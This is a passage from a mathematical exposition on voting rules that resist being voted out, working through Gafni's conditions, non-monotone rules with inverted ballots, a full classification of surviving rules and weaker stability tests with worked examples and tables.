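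This belief needs exactly equal probabilities, which may look contrived. If {1, 2} were slightly more likely than {2, 3}, voter 1 would also vote for the change, and the parity rule would reject it with two votes in favour. Adding a third kind of proposal removes the need for an exact balance. Suppose the probabilities are 46% for {1, 2}, 44% for {2, 3} and 10% for {4, 5}, and the rival accepts any proposal with at least two supporters. Voter 2 gains on 90% of proposals. Voter 1 gains on 46% and loses on 54%, voter 3 gains on 44%, and voters 4 and 5 gain on only 10%. Voter 2 is again the only one in favour, nobody is indifferent, and small changes in the probabilities would not alter this.

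The three conditions in the table are also sufficient if voters expect at most two different profiles. Suppose a rival reverses the outcome for one coalition. The voters who gain are the coalition itself if it was losing, and everyone outside it if it was winning. If the rule is proper, both groups are losing coalitions, so neither can replace the rule. Now suppose the rival reverses the outcomes for two coalitions. If one of them is more likely, the voters who gain overall are those who gain from that reversal, again a losing coalition. If they are equally likely, only the voters who gain from both reversals gain overall, and they form a losing coalition by the overlap condition. Bounded downward sensitivity comes from beliefs with three possible profiles, so it does not follow from the other conditions.

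### The same condition as a limit on backfiring

Gafni restates the overlap condition as a limit on how a rule may violate monotonicity. Suppose a proposal passes when its supporters are the set S, but fails if a group A joins them. Bounded monotonicity violation requires that the proposal still pass whenever a group B that shares no member with A joins S instead.

Because A and B share no member, S ∪ A and S ∪ B have only the members of S in common. By the overlap condition, if both of these larger coalitions lost, S would lose too. But S wins, so if S ∪ A loses, S ∪ B wins.

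The converse also holds, so the two conditions are equivalent. Suppose S and T lose but S ∩ T wins. Adding the rest of S to S ∩ T defeats the proposal, and so does adding the rest of T. These two groups share no member, so the rule violates the bounded condition.

Applied to single voters, the condition means that at most one voter can defeat an accepted proposal by joining its supporters. With n voters, there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs of coalitions that differ by one voter. Each winning coalition can therefore be the smaller one in at most one pair that violates monotonicity. A proper rule has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ winning coalitions, so at most 1/n of the pairs can violate monotonicity. With 23 voters that is about 4%, compared with half under the parity rule.

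Adding the support of a larger group can also defeat an accepted proposal, but all such groups must have members in common. If adding group A's support defeats the proposal and adding group B's does too, then by the overlap condition so does adding the support of only the voters who belong to both. Repeating this step gives a smallest group that can defeat the proposal, and every other such group contains it. In a Talmudic court with 20 votes to convict, for example, the smallest group is the other three judges.

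Mathematicians know families of sets with this property well. Wild (2014), in *The joy of implications, aka pure Horn formulas*, reports that five fields, including database theory and lattice theory, developed the subject, often independently. A typical database constraint is "if two entries share an hour and a room, they also share a course". Bérczi, Boros and Makino (2023), in *Hypergraph Horn Functions*, state the general result that a family of sets containing the full set is closed under intersection if and only if a list of such "if all of these, then also that" constraints describes it.

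A voting rule therefore meets the overlap condition exactly when it can be written as a list of ways to pass, each naming some voters who must be in favour and at most one who must be against. For example, a proposal might pass if voters 1 and 2 support it, or if voter 3 supports it and voter 4 opposes it.

Every rule with such a list meets the condition. Suppose S ∩ T wins in one of the listed ways. The voters who must be in favour belong to both S and T. If one voter must be against, that voter is missing from at least one of S and T. So at least one of them wins in the same way, and they cannot both lose.

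Conversely, take any winning coalition S under a rule that meets the condition. If no losing coalition contains S, put "everyone in S in favour" on the list. Otherwise, pick a voter v from the smallest group that can defeat S by joining it, and put "everyone in S in favour and v against" on the list. Every coalition fitting this description wins, because any losing coalition that contains S must also contain v. Doing this for every winning coalition produces a complete list.

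The list for a monotone rule never has to include an opponent. With the three-voter parity rule, it has to include two, since voter 1's support alone is enough only if voters 2 and 3 both oppose the proposal.

Gafni also calls the overlap condition "downward-closed", which is misleading because a family of sets is usually called downward closed if it contains every subset of each of its members. Valentiner and Volić call this stronger condition on losing coalitions "downward monotonicity", and for yes-or-no rules it is equivalent to monotonicity. They picture a losing coalition of three voters as a filled triangle whose edges and corners must also be losing coalitions. Under Gafni's condition, some edges and corners can win, as long as the overlap of any two losing coalitions also loses. Anyone who took the name in its usual sense would wrongly conclude that every robustly self-maintaining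 rule is monotone.

### How often the outcome can flip

The condition limits which voters can defeat a proposal at any given point, but it does not limit how often the outcome can change as supporters join one after another. Suppose that with six voters, only these four coalitions lose: nobody, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and all six. Each is contained in the next, so the overlap of any two is the smaller one, which loses. The rule therefore meets the condition. If the voters join in numerical order, the outcomes are as follows:

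| Supporters | Outcome |
|---|---|
| nobody | reject |
| 1 | accept |
| 1, 2 | reject |
| 1, 2, 3 | accept |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | reject |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | accept |
| all six | reject |

The outcome changes at every step, and the same pattern works for any number of voters. Blais, Canonne and colleagues (2014), in *Learning circuits with few negations*, measure how far a function is from monotone by the largest possible number of such changes. A monotone rule allows at most one change, from rejection to acceptance. By this measure, the six-voter rule is as far from monotone as the parity rule.

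But the measure depends only on the worst order in which voters can join. Under the parity rule, the outcome changes six times in each of the 720 orders. Under the other rule, it changes six times in only 8 of them. In those orders, voters 1 and 2 join first, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, with either voter first in each pair.

The six-voter rule is not proper, since {1} and the other five voters both win. Requiring a rule to be proper doesn't limit the number of changes either. One rule for five voters accepts whatever voter 1 supports, unless the supporters are exactly {1, 2} or exactly {1, 2, 3, 4}. It is proper because every winning coalition contains voter 1. It is also null-preserving and meets the overlap condition. A winning coalition of three or more has at most two critical members: voter 1 and, in some cases, one voter whose departure would leave {1, 2} or {1, 2, 3, 4}. If the voters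 join in numerical order, the outcome changes five times. The four conditions therefore allow as many changes as there are voters, and meeting them does not guarantee that a rule survives every belief.

### Testing particular rules

The table applies the four conditions to rules from earlier sections and to a new rule that accepts a proposal when voter 1 supports it and voter 2 opposes it.

| Rule | Proper | Null-preserving | Overlap | Bounded downward sensitivity |
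|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supporter out of three | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Anti-dictatorship | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Exactly one supporter out of three | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| At least 13 supporters out of 23 | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Talmudic rule (13 to 22 out of 23) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Parity rule, odd number of voters (three or more) | passes | passes | fails | fails |
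| Voter 1 for and voter 2 against | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Each of the first four rules fails only one condition, and each fails a different one, so none of the conditions follows from the other three.

The Talmudic rule passes the overlap condition because the only losing coalition with more than 12 members is the full court, and the overlap of the full court with any other losing coalition is just that other coalition. More generally, any rule that meets all four conditions still meets them if it is changed to reject unanimous proposals, as the Talmudic rule does.

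The Talmudic rule fails these tests because it requires 13 votes to convict. When exactly 13 judges vote to convict, every one of them is critical, with or without the exception for unanimous verdicts. That exception is the rule's strangest feature, but the failure comes from the vote threshold, which majority voting also has.

An anti-dictatorship is easy to replace, because if nobody wants to change it, the voter whose vote it reverses votes against the change, and the change passes. Anti-dictatorships are the only rules that are proper and meet the overlap condition without being null-preserving.

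To prove this, take any such rule and let L be the overlap of all the losing coalitions. L loses by the overlap condition. The empty coalition wins, because the rule accepts a proposal that nobody supports, so L must have at least one member i. Every losing coalition contains i, so every coalition without i wins. Since the rule is proper, every coalition with i must then lose. The rule therefore accepts exactly the proposals that voter i opposes.

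### Voter 1 for and voter 2 against

The last rule in the table is Gafni's example of a rule that violates monotonicity and still survives. In a group of three or more, it accepts a proposal exactly when voter 1 supports it and voter 2 opposes it. The coalition {1} wins but {1, 2} loses, so the rule is not monotone.

The rule meets the four conditions. Every winning coalition contains voter 1 and not voter 2, so its complement loses, and the rule is proper. The empty coalition does not contain voter 1, so the rule is null-preserving. The list of ways to pass has one entry, which names one opponent, so the rule meets the overlap condition. Voter 1 is the only critical member of any winning coalition.

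Meeting the conditions does not prove that the rule survives, but a direct argument does. Compare it with any rival, under any belief:

- When voters 1 and 2 agree about a proposal, either both get their way or neither does. If the rival reverses the outcome, both gain or lose the same amount.
- When they disagree, the current rule always sides with voter 1. It accepts if voter 1 is for the proposal and voter 2 is against it, and rejects in the opposite case. If the rival reverses the outcome, voter 1 loses and voter 2 gains.

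Voter 2 therefore always gains at least as much from the rival as voter 1 does. If voter 1 is better off under the rival, so is voter 2, and both vote for it. The current rule then rejects the rival, because it rejects any proposal that voter 2 supports. If voter 1 is not better off, voter 1 votes against the rival, and the current rule rejects it for lack of voter 1's support. The rival fails in both cases, so the current rule is robustly self-maintaining.

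Surviving in this way hardly shows that the rule is good. Suppose everyone expects to support every future proposal. The rule would reject them all, and simple majority would accept them all. Everyone therefore votes to adopt simple majority, and the proposal fails because voter 2 supports it. If there are five voters, each equally likely to vote either way and independent of the others, voter 1 gets their way 75% of the time and voters 3 to 5 get theirs half of the time. Voter 2 gets theirs only 25% of the time, which is less than they would with no influence at all. The average is 50%, compared with 60% for a dictatorship.

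The proof also depends on voter 2 voting honestly. In the example where everyone prefers simple majority, voter 2 could get it adopted by voting against it. Gafni's model excludes this, but a real voter 2 would have good reason to do it. If voter 2 voted the opposite way on every question, including ordinary proposals, the rule would in effect require both voters to want a proposal, making it a quasi-dictatorship with a list of one, which survives every belief. The rule is therefore vulnerable only to a voter 2 who votes honestly on ordinary proposals and dishonestly on the rule itself.

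## Which non-monotone rules resist replacement under every belief

Gafni's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a rule to survive every belief. The three-voter rule that accepts a proposal with exactly two supporters meets them but fails under at least one belief. It is null-preserving, and it is proper because a winning pair leaves out only one voter, who loses alone. The losing coalitions are the empty one, the three single voters and the full group, and the overlap of any two of these also loses. It satisfies bounded downward sensitivity because that condition restricts only winning coalitions of three or more voters, and the rule has none.

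The group can still vote the rule out. Suppose the voters believe that the supporters of each future proposal will be {1}, {2} or {1, 2, 3}, with equal probability. Someone then proposes a rule that accepts a proposal whenever voter 1 or voter 2 supports it.

| Supporters | Current rule | Who gets their way | Rival | Who gets their way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | 2 and 3 | accept | 1 |
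| 2 | reject | 1 and 3 | accept | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | reject | nobody | accept | 1, 2 and 3 |

Voters 1 and 2 each get their way a third of the time under the current rule and two thirds of the time under the rival. For voter 3 it is the other way round. So exactly two voters support the rival, and the current rule accepts it. Nobody is indifferent, so small changes in the probabilities would not change anyone's vote. The rival is monotone, so allowing only monotone rivals would not prevent the replacement either.

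The four conditions are sufficient when voters expect at most two profiles, but this belief includes three. The 2026 revision of Gafni's paper still lists the gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions as an open problem.

Apart from the rule that never accepts anything, every rule that resists replacement under every belief is a dictatorship, a trio or a quasi-dictatorship in which some ballots may count in reverse.

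### Who gains from a rival

Under a proper rule, each decision that a rival reverses benefits the members of one losing coalition at the expense of everyone else.

A voter prefers the rival if the reversals that benefit that voter are more probable than those that do not. Conversely, if voters believe that the coalition of future supporters will be drawn from any given probability distribution over losing coalitions, and the rival accepts all of these coalitions, the voters who gain are those whose probability of being a supporter is more than one half.

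A proper, null-preserving rule resists replacement under every belief if and only if it meets the following condition. For every probability distribution over losing coalitions, the voters who are more likely than not to belong to a randomly drawn coalition must themselves form a losing coalition. If a rival rule reverses only decisions the voters never expect, nobody votes for the change, and null-preservation ensures that it fails.

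In the example, the distribution gives {1}, {2} and {1, 2, 3} probability 1/3 each. Voters 1 and 2 each belong to the drawn coalition with probability 2/3, and {1, 2} wins.

### Weights that protect an accepted profile

A winning coalition C can replace the rule if there is a distribution over losing coalitions under which every member of C gains and nobody else does. These conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities, strict for members of C and weak for everyone else, so a theorem about such inequalities removes the need to check infinitely many distributions.

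Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Motzkin transposition theorem* gives a pair of systems of this kind, exactly one of which has a solution. Here the second system asks for a weight aᵢ for each voter, with these properties:

- Members of C have weights of zero or more, and at least one of them has a positive weight.
- Voters outside C have weights of zero or less.
- No losing coalition has a positive total. A coalition's total is the sum of its members' weights minus the sum of everyone else's.

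The theorem requires at least one strict inequality, so C must have at least one member. Null-preservation guarantees this.

Such weights protect the rule because no rival can then benefit every member of C and nobody else. If such a rival existed, we could multiply each voter's net gain by their weight and add the products. No product would be negative, because voters outside C have neither a positive gain nor a positive weight, and at least one would be positive, so the sum would be positive. But the sum is also an average of the totals of losing coalitions, none of which is positive, which is a contradiction.

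The harder direction to prove is that suitable weights exist whenever no belief lets C replace the rule. Ball (2023), in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*, proves a general version of the theorem by eliminating the unknowns one at a time. The proof uses only algebra and also works over the rational numbers, so the weights can always be whole numbers.

For the rule "voter 1 for and voter 2 against", weights of 1 for voter 1, −1 for voter 2 and 0 for everyone else protect every accepted profile:

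| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| for | against | 2 | accept |
| for | for | 0 | reject |
| against | against | 0 | reject |
| against | for | −2 | reject |

For the rule that accepts with exactly two supporters out of three, no weights protect {1, 2}. The coalitions {1}, {2} and {1, 2, 3} all lose, so their totals cannot be positive:

a₁ − a₂ − a₃ ≤ 0

a₂ − a₁ − a₃ ≤ 0

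a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 0

Adding these gives a₁ + a₂ − a₃ ≤ 0. Since a₁ and a₂ cannot be negative and a₃ cannot be positive, all three must be zero, but a member of {1, 2} needs a positive weight.

### Why at most two voters can defeat a proposal

Let C be a winning coalition with protective weights, and let T be the sum of the absolute values of the weights. C has a total of T, the largest possible. If voter i switches sides, the total falls by twice the absolute value of i's weight. If the switch defeats the proposal, the new total cannot be positive, so the absolute value of i's weight must be at least half of T. At most two voters can have weights that large.

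In any accepted profile of a surviving rule, at most two voters could defeat the proposal by switching their own vote in either direction. Gafni's conditions allow three: two supporters who could defeat it by switching to no and one opponent who could defeat it by switching to yes. This happens at {1, 2} under the rule that accepts a proposal only when it has exactly two supporters.

The weights also imply that a voter's support cannot help a proposal in one profile and hurt it in another. Suppose voter i's support does both. Where it helps, i could defeat an accepted proposal by switching from yes to no, so i's weight there is positive and at least half of T. The total is then at least zero in every profile where i votes yes. It is zero only if i's weight is exactly half of T and every other voter with a nonzero weight votes in the way that lowers the total, which happens in at most half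 of these profiles. In the rest the total is positive, so the rule accepts the proposal in at least half of the profiles where i votes yes.

Where i's support hurts, the same reasoning shows that the rule accepts at least half of the profiles in which i is against. Since the rule is proper, it rejects the opposites of those profiles, in which i is in favour. So it accepts exactly half of the profiles with i in favour and rejects the other half. This can happen only if, in both sets of weights, i shares the weight equally with one other voter. This must be the same voter j in both sets, or the rule would both accept and reject some profile. But then j's vote settles the outcome whichever way i votes, so i's support neither helps nor hurts.

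Every ballot under a surviving rule therefore has a fixed direction. If we relabel the ballots that hurt, so that a mark against the proposal counts as support, the relabelled rule is monotone, because no ballot can hurt. It is still proper, because opposite profiles remain opposite after relabelling. Every member of a minimal winning coalition could defeat the proposal by leaving, so these coalitions have at most two members. None is empty, because a monotone rule with an empty winning coalition accepts everything and is not proper.

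The classification of monotone rules that resist replacement under every belief relied on these same properties. So the relabelled rule must be a dictatorship, majority voting among three voters, or a quasi-dictatorship, unless it never accepts anything.

### The complete list

The original rule is thus one of these monotone rules with some ballots inverted, or counted in reverse. The voters with inverted ballots must not form a winning coalition under the monotone rule. If they did, their ballots would count as support for a proposal with no supporters and it would pass, so the rule would not be null-preserving.

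This is also enough for the rule to survive. Whenever it accepts a proposal, either a dictator's vote or the votes of some winning pair are enough to secure the result. For a winning pair, each member gets a weight of 1 if their ballot counts normally and −1 if it is inverted, and everyone else gets 0. The total is positive only if both members vote the way that secures acceptance, so every profile with a positive total is accepted. At least one member's ballot counts normally, because otherwise the two inverted ballots would pass a proposal that nobody supports. That member supports the proposal and has a positive weight, as the theorem requires. For a dictatorship, a weight of 1 for the dictator and 0 for everyone else is enough.

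With three voters, the survivors are these:

| Monotone rule | Ballots that may be inverted | Survivors | Of these, non-monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never accept | none that matter | 1 | 0 |
| Dictatorship | none that matter | 3 | 0 |
| Simple majority | at most one | 4 | 3 |
| Quasi-dictatorship, list of one | at most one of the two | 9 | 6 |
| Quasi-dictatorship, list of two | any on the list, or only the quasi-dictator's | 15 | 12 |
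| Total | | 32 | 21 |

For example, voter 1 might be a quasi-dictator with voters 2 and 3 on the list. If the rule inverts voter 2's ballot, it accepts a proposal when voter 1 supports it and either voter 2 opposes it or voter 3 supports it. If the rule inverts both ballots on the list, it accepts a proposal when voter 1 supports it and at least one of the other two opposes it.

Gafni found two of these rules in a different setting, where three voters each support a proposal independently with the same probability. The first rule accepts the proposal when voter 3 supports it and voters 1 and 2 do not both support it. The second accepts it when voter 1 opposes it and at least one of the other two supports it. Gafni proves that the first rule resists replacement if the probability is below one half, and the second if it is above one half, even when indifferent voters may vote for the change.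 By the classification, both rules resist replacement under every belief if indifferent voters vote to keep the status quo.

Requiring a rule to accept proposals with unanimous support would remove 12 of the 21 surviving non-monotone rules. One of the nine that would remain is simple majority with one inverted ballot, which was the most accurate rule in an earlier example with a voter who is right only 30% of the time.

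### How many rules the published conditions let through

Of the 256 yes-or-no rules for three voters, 39 meet the published conditions. Null-preservation fixes the outcome when nobody is in favour. Under a proper rule, a single voter and the other two cannot both win, so for each of the three ways to split the group, either the single voter wins, the pair wins, or neither does. The full group may win or lose, so 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 rules are both null-preserving and proper.

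Under the overlap condition, a single voter can win only if at least one of the two pairs containing that voter also wins. This reduces the 27 combinations for smaller coalitions to 20, and therefore the number of rules to 40. Bounded downward sensitivity excludes only the unanimity rule, leaving 39.

The seven rules that do not survive accept one or more of the three pairs and nothing else. Any winning pair can replace such a rule by the method that worked for {1, 2}, because each member loses alone and the full group also loses.

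The same classification gives the numbers for larger groups:

| Voters | All yes-or-no rules | Survivors | Monotone survivors | Non-monotone survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 32 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 135 | 31 | 104 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 491 | 81 | 410 |

The monotone figures are one higher than Gafni's counts of weighted majority rules because they include the rule that never accepts anything. Most rules that resist replacement under every belief are non-monotone, but only because there are many ways to choose which ballots to invert. The non-monotone rules concentrate power in the same few voters as the monotone ones.

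The surviving rules are also much less erratic than the published conditions would allow. As supporters join one at a time, a rule that meets those conditions can change its decision as many times as there are voters, but a surviving rule can change its decision at most three times. Under the quasi-dictatorship with voter 2's ballot inverted, for example, a proposal passes when voter 1 joins, fails when voter 2 joins and passes again when voter 3 joins. A quasi-dictatorship can't change its decision more often than that, because after the quasi-dictator has voted, the decision can change only when the last inverted ballot on the list turns against the proposal and when the first normal one turns in its favor. A trio can't exceed three changes either, because only three ballots count.

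### One condition in place of three

Gafni lists the overlap condition, its restatement as bounded monotonicity violation, and bounded downward sensitivity. One condition can take the place of all three, namely that whenever three coalitions lose, the voters who belong to at least two of them also form a losing coalition. If those voters instead form a winning coalition, they can replace the rule under the belief that the three coalitions are equally likely, because they gain from a rival rule that accepts all three.

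The overlap condition is the case where one of the three coalitions is empty. Bounded downward sensitivity is the case where each of the three comes from removing a different critical member from the same winning coalition. The rule that accepts a proposal when exactly two of three voters support it violates the new condition, since {1, 2} wins but {1}, {2} and {1, 2, 3} lose.

So does the five-voter rule that follows voter 1 unless the supporters are exactly {1, 2} or {1, 2, 3, 4}. It meets the published conditions, but {1, 2}, {3} and {1, 2, 3, 4} all lose, while {1, 2, 3}, the set of voters who belong to at least two of them, wins.

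The new condition, combined with being proper and null-preserving, is sufficient as well as necessary. Suppose a rule meets the new condition and accepts the coalition C. Then there are two voters whose ballots guarantee acceptance, however the others vote. Otherwise, for each pair of voters, some losing coalition would place each of the two on the same side as C does.

Take any three voters, and three losing coalitions that each match C on a different pair of them. For each of the three voters, at least two of these coalitions match C, so the voters who belong to at least two of the coalitions form a losing coalition that matches C on all three. Repeating this step extends the match to four voters, then five, and eventually to everyone. This is a contradiction, because a losing coalition that matches C on every voter would be C itself, and C wins.

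So each accepted proposal passes because of two particular ballots. Any two such pairs must share a ballot, cast by the same voter in the same direction. Otherwise one profile could contain the first pair while the opposite profile contained the second, so both would be accepted and the rule would not be proper. As with minimal winning pairs, either all the pairs share one ballot or they form a triangle. The rule is again a dictatorship, a quasi-dictatorship or a trio with some ballots inverted, and null-preservation limits the inversions as before.

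This second proof does not need weights. It shows that if a rule can be replaced under some belief, it can also be replaced under a belief with at most three possible profiles, all equally likely.

### Voters who know that their ballot is inverted

Gafni assumes that people vote honestly, but voters who know that the rule reverses their ballot can mark the opposite box. Voter 3 could do this in the earlier example, where a committee of three reverses one ballot. If each member is equally likely to be for or against a proposal, independently of the others, voter 3 gets their preferred outcome 25% of the time by voting honestly. Marking the opposite box raises this to 75%, the same as for the other two members.

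If every voter with an inverted ballot votes against their own preference, the two reversals cancel out, leaving the underlying monotone rule. The others can vote honestly, because their ballots never hurt the side they support. Every non-monotone survivor therefore becomes a dictatorship, a trio or a quasi-dictatorship in practice. If only some of the affected voters vote this way, the resulting rule is still on the list of survivors, since it has fewer inverted ballots.

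Even the requirement that the rule be null-preserving no longer matters. An anti-dictatorship reverses one voter's ballot, so that voter could always vote for the opposite of what they want and would in effect be a dictator.

No such correction is possible under the parity rule, because whether a yes vote helps or hurts the proposal depends on the other votes. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) gives parity rules as examples of two-option rules that are not strategy-proof but pass a weaker test. A rule fails that test only if a group can recognise a lie as beneficial by looking at which outcomes remain possible. Under parity, both outcomes remain possible however a group votes, as long as somebody outside it also votes. A lie may therefore help the group, but nobody can tell in advance which one will.

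Like the rule "voter 1 for and voter 2 against", the other surviving non-monotone rules can be replaced if voters are honest about ordinary proposals but not about the rule itself. In the trio whose rule inverts voter 3's ballot, suppose the voters are certain that voters 1 and 3, but not voter 2, will support every future proposal. If they vote honestly, the rule counts only voter 1's ballot as support and rejects every proposal. Voters 1 and 3 would both prefer ordinary majority voting, which would accept these proposals. When the group votes on the change, voter 1 votes for it and voter 3 votes against it. The rule counts both ballots as support, so the change passes.

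A belief that puts all the probability on one profile is enough to make the same thing happen to any survivor with an inverted ballot that matters.

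## Stable rules under weaker demands

The rules that are stable under every belief, monotone or not, give most of the power to one, two or three voters. But this test is severe, because no group holds every belief at once. Rules that share power more widely might pass a weaker test, and some of them might be non-monotone.

### One supporting belief

The weakest requirement is that a rule be stable under at least one shared belief. Gafni proves that every proper rule meets this requirement, even with worst-case tie-breaking, and that no other rule does. The three-voter rule that accepts a proposal with exactly two supporters therefore meets it, as do the Talmudic rule and the parity rule for an odd number of voters.

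A single belief supports all of these rules. Under this belief, the possible profiles are in any fixed order, and the first has probability 2/3, the second 2/9, the third 2/27 and so on, with the last profile taking whatever is left. Each profile is then more likely than all the later ones combined, so when voters compare the current rule with a rival, only the earliest profile on which the two differ matters.

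If the current rule rejects the proposal in that profile and the rival accepts it, the proposal's supporters vote for the rival. They are a losing coalition under the current rule, so the rival fails. If the current rule accepts the proposal and the rival rejects it, the proposal's opponents vote for the rival. They also lose, because the current rule is proper. Under the exactly-two rule, for instance, the first difference might be that the rival accepts unanimous proposals. All three voters would then vote for the rival, and it would fail because the current rule requires exactly two votes.

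With worst-case ties, a rule that is not proper is unstable under every belief. If S and the remaining voters are both winning coalitions, consider a rival that differs only in rejecting the proposals that exactly S supports. Nobody outside S can be worse off under the rival and nobody in S can be better off, so everyone outside S may vote for it while S votes against it, and it passes. Status-quo tie-breaking also makes every null-preserving rule stable under some belief, because such a rule always gives everyone their way if voters are sure that nobody will support any future proposal.

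This test excludes little. Of the 256 rules for three voters, 81 are proper, and 69 of those are non-monotone. With status-quo tie-breaking, 155 of the 256 rules pass. The steep belief describes voters who care more about one coming decision, whose supporters are already known, than about everything after it. A rule that depends on such a belief may not last once the belief changes. Simple majority also passes, so passing the test is no reason for a group to prefer a non-monotone rule.

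### Equal odds

A more natural belief is that every profile is equally likely, as if each voter tossed a fair coin. The exactly-two rule is not stable under this belief, because someone can propose a rule under which a proposal passes if voters 1 and 2 both support it.

| Rule | Voter 1 gets their way | Voter 2 gets their way | Voter 3 gets their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two supporters | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
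| Voters 1 and 2 must agree | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Voters 1 and 2 vote for the change and voter 3 votes against it. That makes exactly two supporters, so the change passes.

Gafni shows that, with worst-case ties, only three kinds of rule are stable under equal odds: a dictatorship, an anti-dictatorship and the rule that never accepts anything. The anti-dictatorship is stable because its reversed voter never gets their way. That voter prefers every possible rival and votes for it, which the rule counts as a rejection. Giving up monotonicity therefore adds one kind of rule, in which a single ballot still decides the outcome.

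Even simple majority among three voters fails here, though only because of ties. Voters 1 and 2 get their way three quarters of the time under simple majority and also under the rule that requires both of them to agree. Since they are indifferent between the two rules, both may vote for the change, and two votes are enough to pass it. The general proof for monotone rules is similar. Given any two members of a minimal winning coalition, there is always a rival rule that leaves those two as well off as before and benefits the rest of the coalition.

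If the only alternatives allowed are weighted majority rules, one more rule is stable, the quasi-dictatorship with all the other voters on the list. The quasi-dictator gets their way unless they want a proposal that nobody else supports. The only other weighted rule at least as good for them is dictatorship, which everyone else likes less, and the quasi-dictator cannot pass the change alone.

If all voters have the same probability of supporting a proposal but it isn't one half, some non-monotone rules with inverted ballots also survive. Gafni proves that with three voters and worst-case ties, no surviving rule that ever accepts anything beats a dictatorship on either the sum or the product of the voters' chances of getting their way. The product is a common measure of fairness because it falls sharply when anyone does badly. If ties favour the status quo and voters oppose most proposals,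 the monotone rule that requires two fixed voters to agree does beat a dictatorship on both measures.

### Voters who look ahead

Gafni also considers voters who care where a series of rule changes will end, not just how the current rule compares with the proposed one. The model covers only monotone rules, because under a monotone rule a winning coalition can pass a change no matter how the others vote.

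A set of rules is stable in this model if it meets two conditions. No coalition has reason to start a chain from one rule in the set to another, and from every rule outside the set some coalition has reason to start a chain that ends inside it. A rule survives if it belongs to every stable set. Gafni computed the survivors among weighted rules, assuming equal odds and status-quo tie-breaking:

| Voters | Weighted rules | Survive without foresight | Survive only with foresight |
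|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,683 | 80 | 86 |

Under one of the new four-voter rules, voters 1 and 2 have one vote each, voters 3 and 4 have two each, and a proposal needs four of the six votes to pass. The next table shows how short-sighted voters could lose this rule. Its entries give each voter's chance of getting their way, in sixteenths.

| Rule | Minimal winning coalitions | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
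|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | {3, 4}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Rival | {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} | 11 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| Trio of 1, 2 and 4 | {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} | 12 | 12 | 8 | 12 |

Voters 1, 2 and 3 all gain from the rival rule and can adopt it. But under that rule, voters 1, 2 and 4 could then become a trio, and all three would gain from doing so. This would leave voter 3 with no influence, so if voter 3 foresees it, they vote against the first change, and it fails.

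Under the current rule in this example, every voter gets their way at least 62.5% of the time. None of the 30 four-voter rules that survive without foresight guarantees that every voter gets their way more than 56.25% of the time. With five voters, one of the newly surviving rules gives one voter two votes and the others one each, and requires four of the six votes. Under that rule, voters get their way 66% of the time on average, compared with 65% under a trio.

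Simple majority is unstable in groups of four or five even when voters look ahead, because three of them can gain by forming a trio that nobody can then dislodge. The calculations cover only equal odds, and Gafni has no general method for constructing stable rules in larger groups.

### Voters who want correct decisions

Voters may give up some control if a larger group makes better decisions. In another extension, Gafni assumes that a committee decides by majority and can vote to admit or expel members in a fixed order of seniority. If the committee has i members, each of them values it at

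λ/i + (1 − λ)P(i),

where P(i) is the probability that the committee decides correctly. Each member is independently right with the same probability p, which is above one half. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight voters put on dividing up existing resources, of which every member gets an equal share. Outsiders benefit only from correct decisions.

If λ = 1, only division matters. In any committee of three or more, a bare majority gains by expelling the rest, so only committees of one or two are stable. If λ = 0, only correctness matters and the committee grows to include everyone, or everyone but one if the total is even.

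The values in between can support several outcomes at once. With λ = 0.6 and p = 0.6, committees of one, three and 217 members are all stable. The committee of 217 is worth about 0.402 to each member. If a bare majority of 109 expelled the others, each remaining member would have a larger share, but the smaller committee would make more mistakes, and its value to each of them would fall to about 0.399. The committee of three is worth 0.459 to each member, so its members have no reason to let anyone in.

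The starting point therefore matters, and Gafni suggests that online organisations distribute their voting tokens widely at the outset. A large committee is no longer stable when λ reaches 0.9. The committee also shrinks as voters' judgement improves, because extra members then add less. Gafni mentions help from artificial intelligence as one possible cause of better judgement. Every rule in this model is a majority vote within some group, so none violates monotonicity.

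### Drawing a voter at random

A rule can also share power equally by leaving part of the decision to chance. Hermida-Rivera tests such rules with a version of Koray's idea that a rule should choose itself. Any such rule is equivalent to a lottery over rules that involve no chance. It is self-equivalent if, whatever the voters' rankings, a group using it to choose among voting rules can end up with a lottery equivalent to that rule. As in Koray's model, voters may order tied rules in whatever way helps the rule meet this condition.

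Plurality voting is not stable. Suppose voter 1 ranks three candidates x, y, z, voters 2 and 4 rank them y, z, x, and voter 3 ranks them z, x, y. Plurality elects y. Now let the group use plurality to choose between its current rule and a rival that would elect x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer the rival because they rank x above y, and voters 2 and 4 prefer the current rule. The vote is tied, so the rival has an equal chance of winning.

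A uniform random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, passes. With four voters, it is equivalent to a lottery that gives each voter's dictatorship a one-in-four chance. Each voter can rank their own dictatorship first, so when the group draws a voter to choose the rule, the chances stay the same.

As mentioned earlier, Hermida-Rivera proved that no other self-equivalent rule is anonymous, neutral, efficient and monotone. Efficiency means that a candidate has no chance of winning if everyone prefers the same rival. The monotonicity condition resembles Maskin's in that a candidate's chance of winning must not fall when ballots change, as long as no rival overtakes them on any ballot.

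In a yes-or-no vote, random dictatorship passes a proposal with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Each extra supporter raises that probability, and all voters have the same influence. But a proposal that 90% of voters support still fails one time in ten. The rule is also unstable in Gafni's kind of vote. With five voters, each independently and equally likely to vote yes or no, each voter gets their way 60% of the time under random dictatorship and 69% under simple majority. All five would therefore vote for simple majority, and it would pass whichever voter the group drew.

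### A separate rule for amendments
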